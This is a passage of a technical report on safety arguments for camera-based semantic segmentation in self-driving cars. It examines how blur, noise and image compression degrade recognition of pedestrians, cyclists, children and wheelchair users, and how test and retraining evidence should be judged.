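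Comparing these numbers directly would make the networks in *CORE-MTL* seem far more robust, although their clean mIoU is only about 70%. A safety case that quotes a Cityscapes-C result has to list the corruptions and severities tested.

### Persons and riders

Anghel's bachelor's thesis at the University of Twente, *Effect of image quality in computer vision for semantic segmentation* (2022), has the right design for a safety case. Anghel tested a leading segmenter on road images with compression, motion blur and shot noise, and assessed each class separately because labelling people and vehicles correctly matters more than labelling sky or vegetation.

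Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, give results for every class. They degraded Cityscapes images in three ways. For motion blur they smeared the whole image horizontally over 7, 15 or 25 pixels. For low light they darkened it and added noise, and for occlusion they covered 8%, 15% or 25% of it with a rectangle. Their table numbers the classes without naming them. In the usual Cityscapes order, the IoU for DeepLabV3+ was:

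| Degradation | mIoU | Person | Rider | Bicycle | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 78% | 51% | 79% | 93% |
| Blur, 7 pixels | 73% | 76% | 55% | 76% | 91% |
| Blur, 15 pixels | 59% | 60% | 26% | 65% | 88% |
| Blur, 25 pixels | 43% | 46% | 4% | 49% | 76% |
| Low light, mild | 73% | 75% | 47% | 78% | 91% |
| Low light, medium | 48% | 60% | 26% | 48% | 75% |
| Low light, strong | 26% | 38% | 1% | 18% | 41% |

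The rider column is alarming because riders lose half their IoU at a blur of 15 pixels, while cars lose only five points. The turning car in the earlier calculation blurred the image by about 14 pixels, so 15 is not an extreme setting. The segmenter would therefore perform worst on cyclists when the car turns across their path.

Cheng and Li's figures don't really support their claim that pedestrians are also among the classes that degrade disproportionately fast. In strong low light, the person class keeps about half of its clean IoU, while the mean over all classes keeps a third.

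The low scores for riders could mean that the segmenter labels cyclists as road, or that it labels them as people, in which case the planner still receives a label for a human being. Kamann and Rother saw both kinds of error under blur, mostly far from the camera, where the networks overlooked people or confused them with riders. IoU doesn't distinguish between these errors, so the developer needs a table of which labels the pixels of each class received or, better, a count of the cyclists that the segmenter labelled as neither rider nor person.

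Cheng and Li were mainly interested in vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. They asked three such models what was in the scene and whether it was safe to proceed, and found little connection between the answers and the segmenter's mIoU. However, the models were given the degraded photographs, not the segmenter's output, so the study does not show how a segmentation error affects the rest of a car's software. The models also did so badly on clean images that degradation could hardly make their results worse. On those images, CLIP failed to mention at least one safety-critical kind of object in 94% of cases, and all of Qwen2-VL's answers about safety counted as wrong, largely because only 4% of them contained a clear yes or no.

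In the same paper, SegFormer and DeepLabV3+ have exactly the same mIoU on five of the nine degraded versions. This looks like a copying error, so the paper's comparison between segmenters also needs to be treated with caution.

### Does artificial degradation predict real degradation?

Assumption A1 in the background section's example argument was that the artificial blur in the test images resembles the blur the camera produces on the road. There is reason to doubt such assumptions, starting with those about noise.

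Most benchmarks add noise to the finished image, with the same strength everywhere and independently at each pixel. In a real camera, noise passes through the image signal processor, which spreads it into blotches, smooths some of it away, and brightens dark areas, and the noise in them, more than light ones.

The last effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a short night exposure records 1,000 photons at full brightness, read noise is equivalent to 5 photons, and the processor applies a common brightness curve (output = input^(1/2.2)). The noise is then about 4 grey levels out of 255 on a wall at half of full brightness, but about 9 on a pedestrian's dark coat at 1%. Adding 4 grey levels of noise to the whole image would therefore put far too little noise on the coat.

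Kamann and Rother make noise more realistic by adding it to values proportional to the amount of light and making dark pixels noisier than bright ones. They also compute lens blur with optical design software, so that it grows towards the edges of the image. This noise and blur harmed segmentation much less than the simple versions did.

The realistic noise may have been weaker than the simple noise, because nobody matched their strengths, so these results don't establish that simple benchmarks exaggerate the problem. The lens blur was also based on a lens design rather than on a lens that had lost focus in the heat. A fair comparison would add noise to raw sensor data, in photons, run the data through the car's own image processor, and compare the result with an image that had noise of equal strength added after processing.

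The other approach is to compare with photographs taken in real bad conditions. ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, contains labelled street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) took segmenters trained on Cityscapes and tested them on ACDC and on 15 artificial corruptions at severity 3. They then computed the correlation between the scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that one score predicts the other perfectly, along a straight line.

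| Artificial test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for relative comparisons. This is reasonable for choosing between networks, but a correlation of 0.76 accounts for only 58% of the variation (0.76²), and part of the correlation may arise because good networks tend to perform well on everything. The proxy can fail for single conditions. For example, artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The poor result for night is less surprising because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes images brighter.

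A safety case needs more than a ranking, because the 4.5% limit applies to the miss rate itself. Yang and colleagues found that DeepLabV3+ had an mIoU of 36% on the artificially degraded images of Cityscapes-C, but 63% on ACDC's real images of fog and 13% on its night images. A developer who used the Cityscapes-C average to estimate performance at night would greatly overestimate it.

ACDC also has no separate sets for blur and sensor noise. Its night images surely contain both, but mixed with darkness, glare and street lamps, so the developer can't use them to check an artificial blur test and has to use the car's own camera instead. One way is to park the car in front of mannequins of different sizes, including a child and a wheelchair user, and photograph them sharp, then with the lens out of focus and with short exposures in dim light. If the segmenter misses the same figures in the real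 degraded photographs as in artificially degraded copies of the sharp ones, the developer has evidence for A1, at least for those degradations and that camera.

### Training on degraded images

If the segmenter fails the test, the obvious remedy is to train it on degraded images too. Fischer, Blum and colleagues (2022) did this with compressed images in *Robust Deep Neural Object Detection and Segmentation for Automotive Driving Scenario*. Other researchers change the training images in ways that no camera would. *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers* (2020) did this to try to make networks rely more on shape, because they tend to recognise things by texture, which noise destroys.

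Hamscher and colleagues applied the same idea by dividing each Cityscapes image into up to 32 random cells and repainting each cell in the style of a different artwork. The outlines and labels stayed the same, but the textures no longer helped identify objects. Training on images with 16 cells produced the doubled robustness score described above.

The gain was large for noise and small for blur. When only some of the cells were repainted in training, DeepLabV3+ handled blur about as badly as before. Most of the blur settings were extreme. The mildest corresponds to a disc about 4 pixels wide, close to the 3.6 pixels of the lens that had lost focus in the heat. The strongest is 40 times as wide as the mildest. Two of the other degradations, which scramble or remove parts of the image's frequency content, have no obvious counterpart in a car's camera.

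On clean images, vulnerable road users paid part of the price:

| Class | IoU, normal training | IoU, painted training |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 94% | 92% |
| Person | 82% | 73% |
| Rider | 61% | 53% |
| Bicycle | 76% | 68% |
| Motorcycle | 60% | 34% |

Hamscher and colleagues did not publish these figures for degraded images, so it is unclear whether results for people improved on those images as much as they worsened on sharp ones. The loss matters because the camera records most approaches in sharp images, where even a small rise in the miss rate can use up the risk budget. Repainting only half of the cells kept the clean mIoU at 71%.

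Yang and colleagues tested six of their segmenters on both Cityscapes-C and ACDC, which provides the best check on whether robust training helps outside the benchmark. Early in training, their method identifies the parts of the network's first stage that respond most steadily to degraded images, keeps them, and replaces the rest with altered copies of the parts it kept.

| Segmenter | Change on Cityscapes-C | Change on ACDC | ACDC at night, before and after |
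|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | +3.0 | +0.1 | 13.3%, 11.0% |
| PSPNet | +3.5 | +1.6 | 9.7%, 10.9% |
| Mask2Former | +6.3 | −0.2 | 25.5%, 23.7% |
| CCNet | +4.0 | −0.3 | 8.7%, 13.9% |
| DANet | +4.0 | +0.1 | 9.2%, 10.0% |
| GCNet | +3.5 | +3.8 | 5.6%, 10.7% |

All six networks improved on artificial corruptions, but four hardly changed on real ones. Mask2Former gained the most on the benchmark and got slightly worse on ACDC. The correlation of 0.76 came from comparing different networks, so it doesn't show that training that improves a network on the benchmark will also improve it on the road.

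Robust training weakens the benchmark as evidence if it uses the same software that produces the test images, because the segmenter may have learned the quirks of that software. *Instant Video Models* (2025) reports large gains from add-on modules that steady a network's output over a video. With modules trained for the corruptions in the test, the mIoU of DeepLabV3+ under impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, rose from 5% to 40%. This is good evidence of performance under this artificial noise, but little evidence of performance with a real sensor at night. The developer should keep some degradations out of training, test on those and on real images, and repeat every earlier test on the retrained network.

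A module that steadies the output by carrying information from one frame to the next could change the pattern of 14 misses in 55 frames. It can bridge a short gap in which the segmenter loses a pedestrian, but it could also carry a miss forward. A test on single images can't detect the difference, so the developer has to count whole approaches.

### Denoising first

The developer can clean up the image before it reaches the segmenter instead of changing the segmenter. *DriveGuard* (2021) shows an example in which noise made cyclists vanish from the segmenter's output, and proposes a network that restores the image first. Because the segmenter stays the same, its results on clean images remain valid if the car bypasses the restoration step whenever the image is good.

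The restoring network estimates what the clean scene looked like, and its estimate can be wrong. *Beyond Classification* added noise to photographs and removed it with a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators. In a picture of a boat, the denoiser removed the boat, and the segmentation was empty. A child far down a dark street covers many fewer pixels than that boat presumably did, and may be hard for a denoiser to distinguish from noise.

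The denoised image can also look sharp, so neither an engineer nor a later software component would detect that a person is missing. Image quality measures would not reveal it either, because erasing one small figure hardly changes them. The developer has to test the denoiser and the segmenter together, count the people missed, and list everyone the segmenter found in the degraded image but missed in the restored one. The degradation monitor should run on the image before restoration.

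### Certificates

The segmenter could still fail on a new degraded image, however many the developer tests. A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a pixel keeps its label under every change to the image up to a stated size. Formal methods calculate, layer by layer, the range of values the network can produce under all such changes. These ranges tend to widen with each layer, so for a large segmenter they quickly become too wide to be useful.

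Randomised smoothing is a statistical method that also works with large networks:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Run the segmenter on all the copies and give each pixel the label it received most often.
3. From the votes, calculate a lower bound p on the probability of that label. If p is not above one half, leave the pixel without a certificate.
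4. Otherwise, the pixel's winning label can't change as long as the change to the image is smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 for p = 0.99. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value of every pixel.

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 is very strong noise, about 64 of 255 grey levels. With p = 0.99, it gives R = 0.58. A Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million colour values, so a change spread evenly over all of them can be at most 0.58/√6,300,000 = 0.00023 per value. This is 6% of one grey level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. If only part of the image changes, the guarantee covers a change of one grey level in each of about 7,300 pixels, or 0.35% of the image. Mild sensor noise with a standard deviation of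 2% of full brightness has a total size of about 50, which is 86 times R.

So the certificate does not cover the noise in this section, let alone blur that changes every edge in the picture. It can support a claim that tiny changes to an image won't change a label, which is useful against some deliberate attacks.

The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the segmenter. Even if all runs agree, it takes 688 of them to show with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99 for one pixel, so a car processing ten images per second would need almost 7,000 runs per second. The segmenter also has to work under the added noise, and the results above suggest that most would not. One way around this is to denoise each copy first, but the boat disappeared in that setting.

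A label that stays the same across noisy copies of an image can still be wrong. If the segmenter labels a pedestrian as road in 99% of the copies, the method certifies "road".

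## Deciding how much image compression is acceptable

Noise and blur depend on the light, the weather and the state of the lens, but engineers choose the codec, the pair of programs that compresses and decompresses the images. They can run the same codec on test images, which allows a stronger safety argument than for noise or blur, as long as nothing about the codec changes afterwards.

### Why cars compress images

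A camera with 8 million pixels, 12 bits per pixel and 30 frames per second produces 8,000,000 × 12 × 30 bits, or about 2.9 gigabits, every second. That is 1.3 terabytes per hour for one camera. Lossless compression, which preserves every pixel, typically makes photographs only two or three times smaller. To save more, engineers use lossy compression, which discards detail. They have three uses for it:

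- **Inside the car:** The camera sends its images over several metres of cable to the computer that runs the segmenter. Compressed images need a less expensive link, but any lost detail affects the car's driving immediately.
- **Storage:** Developers keep images to train and test later versions of the segmenter. Sakthi, Kerofsky and colleagues, in *Impact of Video Compression Artifacts on Fisheye Camera Visual Perception Tasks*, put the volume in the order of exabytes (millions of terabytes), stored for more than ten years.
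- **Remote operation:** A person in a control centre takes over when the car meets a situation it can't handle. Zhang, Sleder and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks*, measured how fast American 5G networks carry data from a vehicle. The rate was below 10 megabits per second in almost 70% of measurements, which is about 1/290 of what the camera above produces.

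### How JPEG and video codecs discard detail

JPEG, the most common format for photographs, works in five steps:

1. Convert each pixel's red, green and blue into one brightness value and two colour values. Encoders usually store the colour values at a lower resolution, because people barely notice the difference.
2. Divide the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
3. Describe each block as a sum of 64 fixed patterns, from uniform grey to a fine checkerboard. A number called a coefficient gives the strength of each pattern. This frequency transform loses practically nothing.
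4. Divide each coefficient by a step size and round the result to a whole number. Fine patterns generally get larger steps. Weak patterns become zero, and most of the loss happens here.
5. Pack the whole numbers without further loss. Long runs of zeros take up very little space.

Suppose the left half of a block shows a dark coat and the right half a hedge that is 7 grey levels brighter, out of 255. Apart from uniform grey, the strongest pattern in this block has a coefficient of about 25. With a step of 11, the encoder rounds 25/11 to 2, the decoder restores 22, and the edge of the coat stays visible. If the steps are 55 or more, every coefficient except the one for uniform grey rounds to zero, so the decoded block is a single shade with no visible edge.

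With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 0.5 metres wide at 60 metres spans 1,000 × 0.5 / 60 ≈ 8 pixels, or about one block. A child 0.3 metres wide spans about the same width at 35 metres, where the car in the running example has to start braking. All the detail that distinguishes the child from the background is then in a column of a few blocks.

Video codecs such as H.264 and H.265 also use the similarity between successive frames. The encoder sends a complete image, called a keyframe, only occasionally. For the frames in between, it predicts each block from other frames and sends only the difference, transformed and rounded much as in JPEG. If the rounding removes the difference, the decoder outputs the prediction instead of what the camera recorded.

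If the camera takes ten frames per second and the encoder sends a keyframe every two seconds, a damaged block can therefore persist for up to 20 frames. That is enough time for the 14 misses that make up the dangerous pattern in the running example.

### What compression costs, and what retraining recovers

In *GAN- vs. JPEG2000 Image Compression for Distributed Automotive Perception* (2019), Löhdefink, Bär and colleagues used two codecs to compress Cityscapes images to 0.0625 bits per pixel, 1/384 of their original size. One was JPEG2000, a successor to JPEG that doesn't use JPEG's 8-by-8 transform. The other was a learned codec, in which one network encodes the image and a second decodes it. During training, a third network learns to distinguish decoded images from real ones, which pushes the decoder towards realistic results.

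On validation images, the segmenter's mIoU was 3.9 points higher with the learned codec than with JPEG2000. But the learned codec's peak signal-to-noise ratio, the usual measure of how closely a decoded image matches the original, was 5.91 decibels worse, which means its pixel errors were about twice as large. An engineer who relied on this measure would have chosen the worse codec for this segmenter.

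Retraining the segmenter on decoded images made a much bigger difference than the choice of codec. These are the mIoU results on the test set:

| Segmenter's training | Original images | JPEG2000 | Learned codec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 75.3% | 46.0% | 50.4% |
| Then JPEG2000 images | 70.8% | 65.0% | 59.7% |
| Then images from the learned codec | 66.3% | 57.6% | 63.0% |

Retraining added 19 points for JPEG2000 and almost 13 for the learned codec, which put JPEG2000 ahead. This undermines the paper's conclusion that standard codecs such as JPEG2000 will probably not solve the problem of overloaded data links in cars. But neither codec is acceptable at this bitrate, since even the best result is 10 points below the result for original images.

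Accuracy can also fall when the training images and the live images come from different codecs. In the table, the segmenter retrained for the learned codec scored 7.4 points less on JPEG2000 images than the one retrained for JPEG2000. Both retrained segmenters also got worse on original images, so a car would lose accuracy whenever it bypassed the codec. Training on both original and decoded images reduces this problem. On the validation set, a segmenter trained this way scored 74.0% on original images and 63.4% on decoded ones, compared with 77.6% and 48.1% for one trained only on originals.

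Milder compression reduces segmentation accuracy less. Faykus, Selee and colleagues tested JPEG compression on off-road images in *Lossy Compression to Reduce Latency of Local Image Transfer*. At a ratio of 17 to 1, the mIoU of a fast segmenter fell from 78.9% to 67.9%, and retraining on equally compressed images raised it to 74.9%. They split the images randomly between training and testing, so near-identical frames may have ended up in both sets and made these results too favourable.

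Compression also takes time. In the same study, mild compression delayed the images because encoding took more time than sending smaller files saved. Even the best setting made transferring a single image only 6% faster. The developer therefore has to measure the whole delay, including encoding and decoding.

Neither study reports how many people the segmenter missed. Zhang and colleagues give results by class for a network that detects objects in several camera images at once. As JPEG compression increased, its accuracy fell most for pedestrians and motorcycles. The same network also became worse at outlining the drivable area and pedestrian crossings. The test used only 81 samples, too few to show how large the losses are, but the results are a reason to examine these classes closely.

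### When compression seems to help

*A Structured Analysis of the Video Degradation Effects* (Berger, 2021) compressed 1,026 KITTI images, each showing one pedestrian, with four video encoders at 52 quality levels, in colour and in greyscale, producing 426,816 images. A detector found 68.8% of the pedestrians in the original images. Its best result on the compressed colour images ranged from 72.1% to 73.6%, depending on the encoder.

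Compression may really help, for instance by removing noise that causes detection errors. But Berger chose the best results from 52 compression levels after seeing them all, and some levels would probably beat the original by chance. A developer would have to choose one level and confirm the gain on new images. The average can also rise even if the detector misses some pedestrians it found before. The test used single frames, so it doesn't show how long misses last in compressed video.

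### Codecs that change their own settings

Many newer designs adjust the compression to the scene. The University of Warwick's semantic-aware codec is one of them.

*Semantic-aware Video Compression for Automotive Cameras* (Wang, Chan and Donzella, 2022) describes running a segmenter before the encoder, which then compresses buildings, vegetation and sky more heavily than the road, vehicles and people. When the decoded video was segmented again, mIoU was 2.7 points higher than with uniform H.264 compression at about the same file size. IoU rose by only 0.45 points in the important region, which was compressed less heavily.

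Most of the gain therefore came from the background, which the encoder had compressed more heavily. This may be because the jump in quality marks the outlines drawn by the first segmentation, making them easier to find again. The score also has no separate class for people.

The safety problem is that an error by the first segmenter can cause one by the second. If the first segmenter mistakes a pedestrian for part of a hedge, the encoder discards more of the pedestrian's detail, and the second segmenter is more likely to miss them too. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by treating everything as important unless the segmenter identifies it as background, but the encoder still discards detail from a pedestrian whom the segmenter confidently mislabels as background.

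Wan, Park and Seok (2026), in *OASIS*, simulate an image sensor that performs the 8-by-8 transform itself and drops the finest patterns. After each frame, a controller sets how many patterns to drop from the next one, based on the average confidence of the network's detections. Across several tasks, including segmentation of the drivable area, this reduced the data about sixfold and lowered performance by at most 1.5%. In a crowded square at night, the compression ratio varied between 1 and 21, where a ratio of 21 keeps only 3 of the 64 patterns.

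Average confidence is a risky signal because it doesn't count missed people. Suppose the network detects three pedestrians with confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, an average of 0.7. If stronger compression makes the third pedestrian disappear, the average rises to 0.9, which favours more compression. Wan and colleagues checked that confidence matches precision, the share of detections that are correct, but precision doesn't count misses either.

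Compression can also be strongest in the most dangerous situations. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Semantic Communication with Residual Quantization for Resilient Vehicular Networks*, simulated cars that send images to one another, with a controller that chooses among three quality levels based on network conditions and the deadline. The controller chose the highest quality 99.6% of the time in ordinary cruising, but always chose the lowest in the collision scenario. A detector found 78% of nearby vehicles at the highest quality and 71% at the lowest, compared with 87% in the original JPEG files.

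Lowering image quality makes sense for the network, because a sharp image that arrives too late is useless. But a detection rate averaged over all driving would mostly reflect cruising, so the safety case needs the detection rate at the image quality the car uses in each hazardous scenario.

### Images for remote operators

*SEG-JPEG* (Donnelly, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of remote operation of a delivery vehicle in Oxford. Where the 4G signal was very weak, delays grew sharply above 600 kilobits per second. At 500 kilobits per second, H.264 video became unusable when the vehicle moved, because frames tore and remnants of earlier frames obscured pedestrians crossing the road.

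In one alternative, a neural network in the vehicle highlights the road users in greyscale JPEG images, and the vehicle sends ten of these per second, each about 6 kilobytes. The median delay from camera to screen was 198 milliseconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 2.2 metres. Because each image is encoded independently, damage to one doesn't spread to the next.

If the network in the vehicle misses a pedestrian, however, the operator sees an unmarked grey figure next to brightly coloured ones in a poor image. A safety case therefore can't count this operator as an independent check on the segmenter. Donnelly and colleagues judged the images by eye and did not measure how many pedestrians operators noticed.

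### The equivalence claim

For blur, the developer has to assume that artificial blur resembles the real thing. For compression, no such assumption is necessary, because the developer can pass test images through the car's own encoder and decoder. If the codec and its settings are fixed, the developer can claim that the segmenter works practically as well on decoded images as on originals:

miss rate on decoded images − miss rate on originals ≤ margin

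The margin has to come from the risk budget. If the segmenter misses 4.0% of pedestrians in the original images and the limit is 4.5%, the margin can be at most 0.5 percentage points. Differences this small matter because, if misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames is about 3.6 times as high at a miss rate of 5.0% as at 4.5%.

Finding no significant difference doesn't establish equivalence, because a small or noisy test can miss a large loss. *An Efficient Semantic Segmentation Transformer for In-Car or Distributed Applications* (Nazir, Inti and colleagues, 2025) compares segmenters with versions that compress the network's intermediate results instead of the image. For the smallest network, the mIoU was 76.7% without compression and 76.9% with it, but the uncertainty was more than 3 points either way, so a loss of several points remains possible. For a larger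 network, the results were 80.9% and 81.0% with an uncertainty of 0.2 points, which is much better evidence of equivalence, at least in mIoU.

To test the claim for pedestrians, the developer runs the segmenter on both versions of each image. Let b be the number of people it finds only in the original, c the number it finds only in the decoded version, and n the number of people in the test. If each person appears once, the increase in the miss rate is (b − c)/n, and with 95% confidence it is at most about

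(b − c)/n + 1.645 × √(b + c)/n

Here are two invented results with a margin of 0.5 points:

| Group | n | b | c | Increase | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 10,000 | 60 | 40 | 0.2 points | 0.36 points | Pass |
| Wheelchair users | 500 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 points | 0.94 points | Not shown |

The measured increase is the same, but the smaller group doesn't provide enough evidence. The developer should also check whether many of the 60 people missed because of compression belong to one group, such as children.

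The test has to include the other degradations. Equivalence in daylight is weak evidence of equivalence at night, when noise takes up part of the encoder's data. The developer should add noise and blur before encoding, as happens in the car, and compare the results at each severity. For a video codec, the developer also has to encode whole approaches and count those with 14 or more misses.

Equivalence only lets the developer apply existing findings about the segmenter to decoded images. A segmenter that misses too many cyclists in original images may miss just as many in decoded ones and still pass the equivalence test. Retraining complicates the claim because the developer then has to compare the new segmenter on decoded images with the old one on originals. Where the original images are available, it is simpler to encode them all and test the final segmenter directly against the limit.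 The equivalence claim is most useful for evidence that is hard to repeat, such as test drives.

### What breaks the claim

"Fixed settings" can mean a fixed quality or a fixed amount of data per second (bitrate). At a fixed quality, a complicated scene produces more data and can overload the link. At a fixed bitrate, the encoder uses larger rounding steps in complicated scenes, such as a crowded crossing in the rain. The developer then has to show equivalence at the largest steps the encoder may use, and make the car treat any image compressed with larger steps as degraded.

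**New encoder software.** Standards such as H.264 and H.265 specify how to decode the data but not which detail the encoder discards. Berger tested two H.265 encoders, one in software and one built into a graphics chip. On greyscale images, the detector found at best 58.8% of pedestrians with the first and 61.5% with the second. An update to the encoder therefore requires a new test, even if the format and bitrate stay the same.

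Löhdefink and colleagues assumed a link without errors, as tests on stored files usually do. A real link can lose packets, leaving part of a frame missing, and a video decoder may fill the gap with old content that looks plausible. The receiver should detect missing data and mark every affected frame as invalid until the next keyframe. Encoding every frame separately limits the damage to one frame but needs more data.

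Many public driving images are already JPEG files, so they have lost detail before any test begins. Luo and colleagues, for example, used JPEG images as their originals. If a developer compresses such a file again with the same block grid and quantization steps, the image hardly changes, so the test shows almost no loss and misses the damage from the first compression.

The opposite mismatch can occur when the stored training images are compressed but the car uses uncompressed ones. Sakthi and colleagues tested this by training a detector on compressed images from wide-angle fisheye cameras and testing it on the originals. At a medium compression setting, average precision, a combined score for misses and false alarms, fell by 0.6 points in the centre of the image and by 1.4 points towards the edges. The edges of a side camera's image can include people standing close to the car, so the developer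 should report results for the edges separately.

Berger recommends preserving as much information as possible, preferably all of it, when collecting data. This may be too expensive for a whole fleet, but the developer can at least store the test set and all recordings of rare road users losslessly. When the codec changes, the developer can encode these recordings again and repeat the test. If only lossy copies exist, the developer has to find and film such road users again.

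## Showing that rare and vulnerable road users are recognised

The main requirement must hold for each group of pedestrians separately, but most driving datasets label all pedestrians "person". Nearly all the examples are adults standing or walking, so the score for the class mostly measures how well the system recognises those adults.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, labelled 20,115 pedestrians in street images by age and tested eight pedestrian detectors on them. Only 591 were children. On average, the detectors missed 23.8% of the adults and 43.9% of the children, or 24.3% of all pedestrians. If the detectors had missed every child, the overall rate would still have been 26.0%.

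The label can also leave out part of what the car must not hit. A baby in a pram may have no visible pixels. In the running example, the segmenter counts as recognising a parent if it labels half of the parent's pixels as person, even if it labels the pram in front of them as road. The developer therefore also has to label the parent and the pram as a unit. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) did this for wheelchairs in *PMMA*. Where one person pushes another, they labelled the pair as a group and each person separately.

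### Children and adults in poor light

Li and colleagues used four sets of images from vehicle cameras in Europe and the United States. They labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and hardly hidden. Two people independently judged each pedestrian's age and sex, and a third settled disagreements. Li and colleagues tested detectors, so their numbers do not carry over directly to a segmenter.

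All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. The two best missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children, so a developer who chose the best detector would still get one that misses children about five times as often as adults.

Size is a likely reason that the detectors missed children more often than adults. The children's boxes were smaller than the adults', and the pedestrians that the detectors missed also had smaller boxes. Li and colleagues did not compare children with adults of the same height in pixels. If the difference disappears in that comparison, a camera with higher resolution should help, but if it remains, the network probably needs more children in its training data. The crash limit applies either way, because a child 35 metres away is small in the image.

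Li and colleagues also removed up to 80% of the adults from the test data, and the gap hardly changed. This is expected, because removing adults at random does not change the share of adults that a detector misses. The result doesn't show whether better-balanced training data would help.

The table gives average miss rates under different conditions. The numbers of children follow from the published percentages.

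| Condition | Adults | Children | Gap in points | Children in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 18.8% | 41.3% | 22.5 | 520 |
| Night | 37.7% | 63.2% | 25.5 | 71 |
| No rain | 17.9% | 39.2% | 21.3 | 433 |
| Rain | 29.1% | 50.6% | 21.6 | 20 |
| High contrast | 23.5% | 41.6% | 18.1 | 76 |
| Medium contrast | 23.1% | 44.2% | 21.1 | 391 |
| Low contrast | 26.0% | 44.4% | 18.3 | 124 |

Li and colleagues conclude that darkness makes the bias worse, but the evidence for age is weak. The gap grew by three points, but with 71 children the miss rate of a single detector has a standard error of almost six points. The gap narrowed for three of the eight detectors, and the ratio between the two miss rates fell from 2.2 to 1.7. Most of the night images also came from different recordings than the day images. The table does show that the detectors missed most of the children at night, and a safety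 case has to address that whether or not the gap has widened.

There is better evidence that detectors miss women more often than men at night. By day, the detectors missed 17.3% of women and 17.2% of men. At night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. The cause is unknown. A fairness test run only in daylight would not have found this difference. Li and colleagues studied skin tone only in the American images and found no significant average difference by day or by night.

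The contrast levels describe the whole photograph, so they don't show whether a particular pedestrian stood out from the background. Li and colleagues suggest brightening images and raising their contrast to reduce the bias. But their results compare different photographs, so a developer would have to test this on the same images before and after adjusting them.

The study does not cover fog, partly because fog hides the features people use to judge someone's age or sex. Any badly degraded image has the same problem. The developer can take the labels from the sharp images, as in the standard test, or film people whose group is already known.

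### Wheelchairs, walkers and canes

Li and colleagues left out disability because they could not identify it reliably in ordinary street images. Other datasets include mobility aids. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes the best known of these, which has more than 17,000 images, all from indoor settings such as hospitals. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) introduced a dataset of traffic scenes with labels for elderly people and for users of wheelchairs, walkers, scooters, crutches and canes.

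Liu and colleagues filmed volunteers in a car park in Montreal and labelled about 28,000 images. They trained seven detectors on some of the images and tested them on the rest. The table gives the best average precision that any of the seven reached in these tests.

| Category | Best average precision |
|---|---|
| Person in a wheelchair, alone | 72% |
| Person walking with a walker | 52% |
| Pedestrian without an aid | 44% |
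| Cane user | 14% |

The low score for cane users is less serious than it looks, because the detectors often labelled them as pedestrians without an aid, and a car would still treat them as people. The mislabelling does matter if the planner relies on every pedestrian seeing the car coming, since someone with a white cane may not see it.

The high score for wheelchair users shows that detectors can learn to recognise them from suitable examples, but it is weak evidence that a segmenter trained on Cityscapes would recognise them. The camera was also on a pole four metres high, the volunteers were graduate students who did not normally use the mobility aids, and the dataset contains only three wheelchairs. Wheelchairs vary a good deal, as *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) points out in a study of passengers boarding automated vehicles.

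None of these studies has a category for people lying on the road, people with prams or riders of unusual vehicles such as handcycles, so the developer starts without even a rough figure for these groups.

### Reflective clothing at night

Clothing, as well as age or disability, can make a pedestrian's appearance rare. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested the braking systems of three cars for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers. Each car approached a crossing adult mannequin at 40 km/h in the dark. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. All three cars used cameras and two also had radar.

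The Honda hit the mannequin in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each outfit. These are the results with low beams:

| Car | Street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
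| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reflective strips on the joints help human drivers recognise a walking person, but neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed down when the test pedestrian wore them. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected separate pieces instead of a human figure. They could not confirm this because they tested complete braking systems and had no access to what the cameras' software detected. They ran at most three trials per condition and did no significance tests. Road workers also usually wear the strips on bright fabric, which the test did not include.

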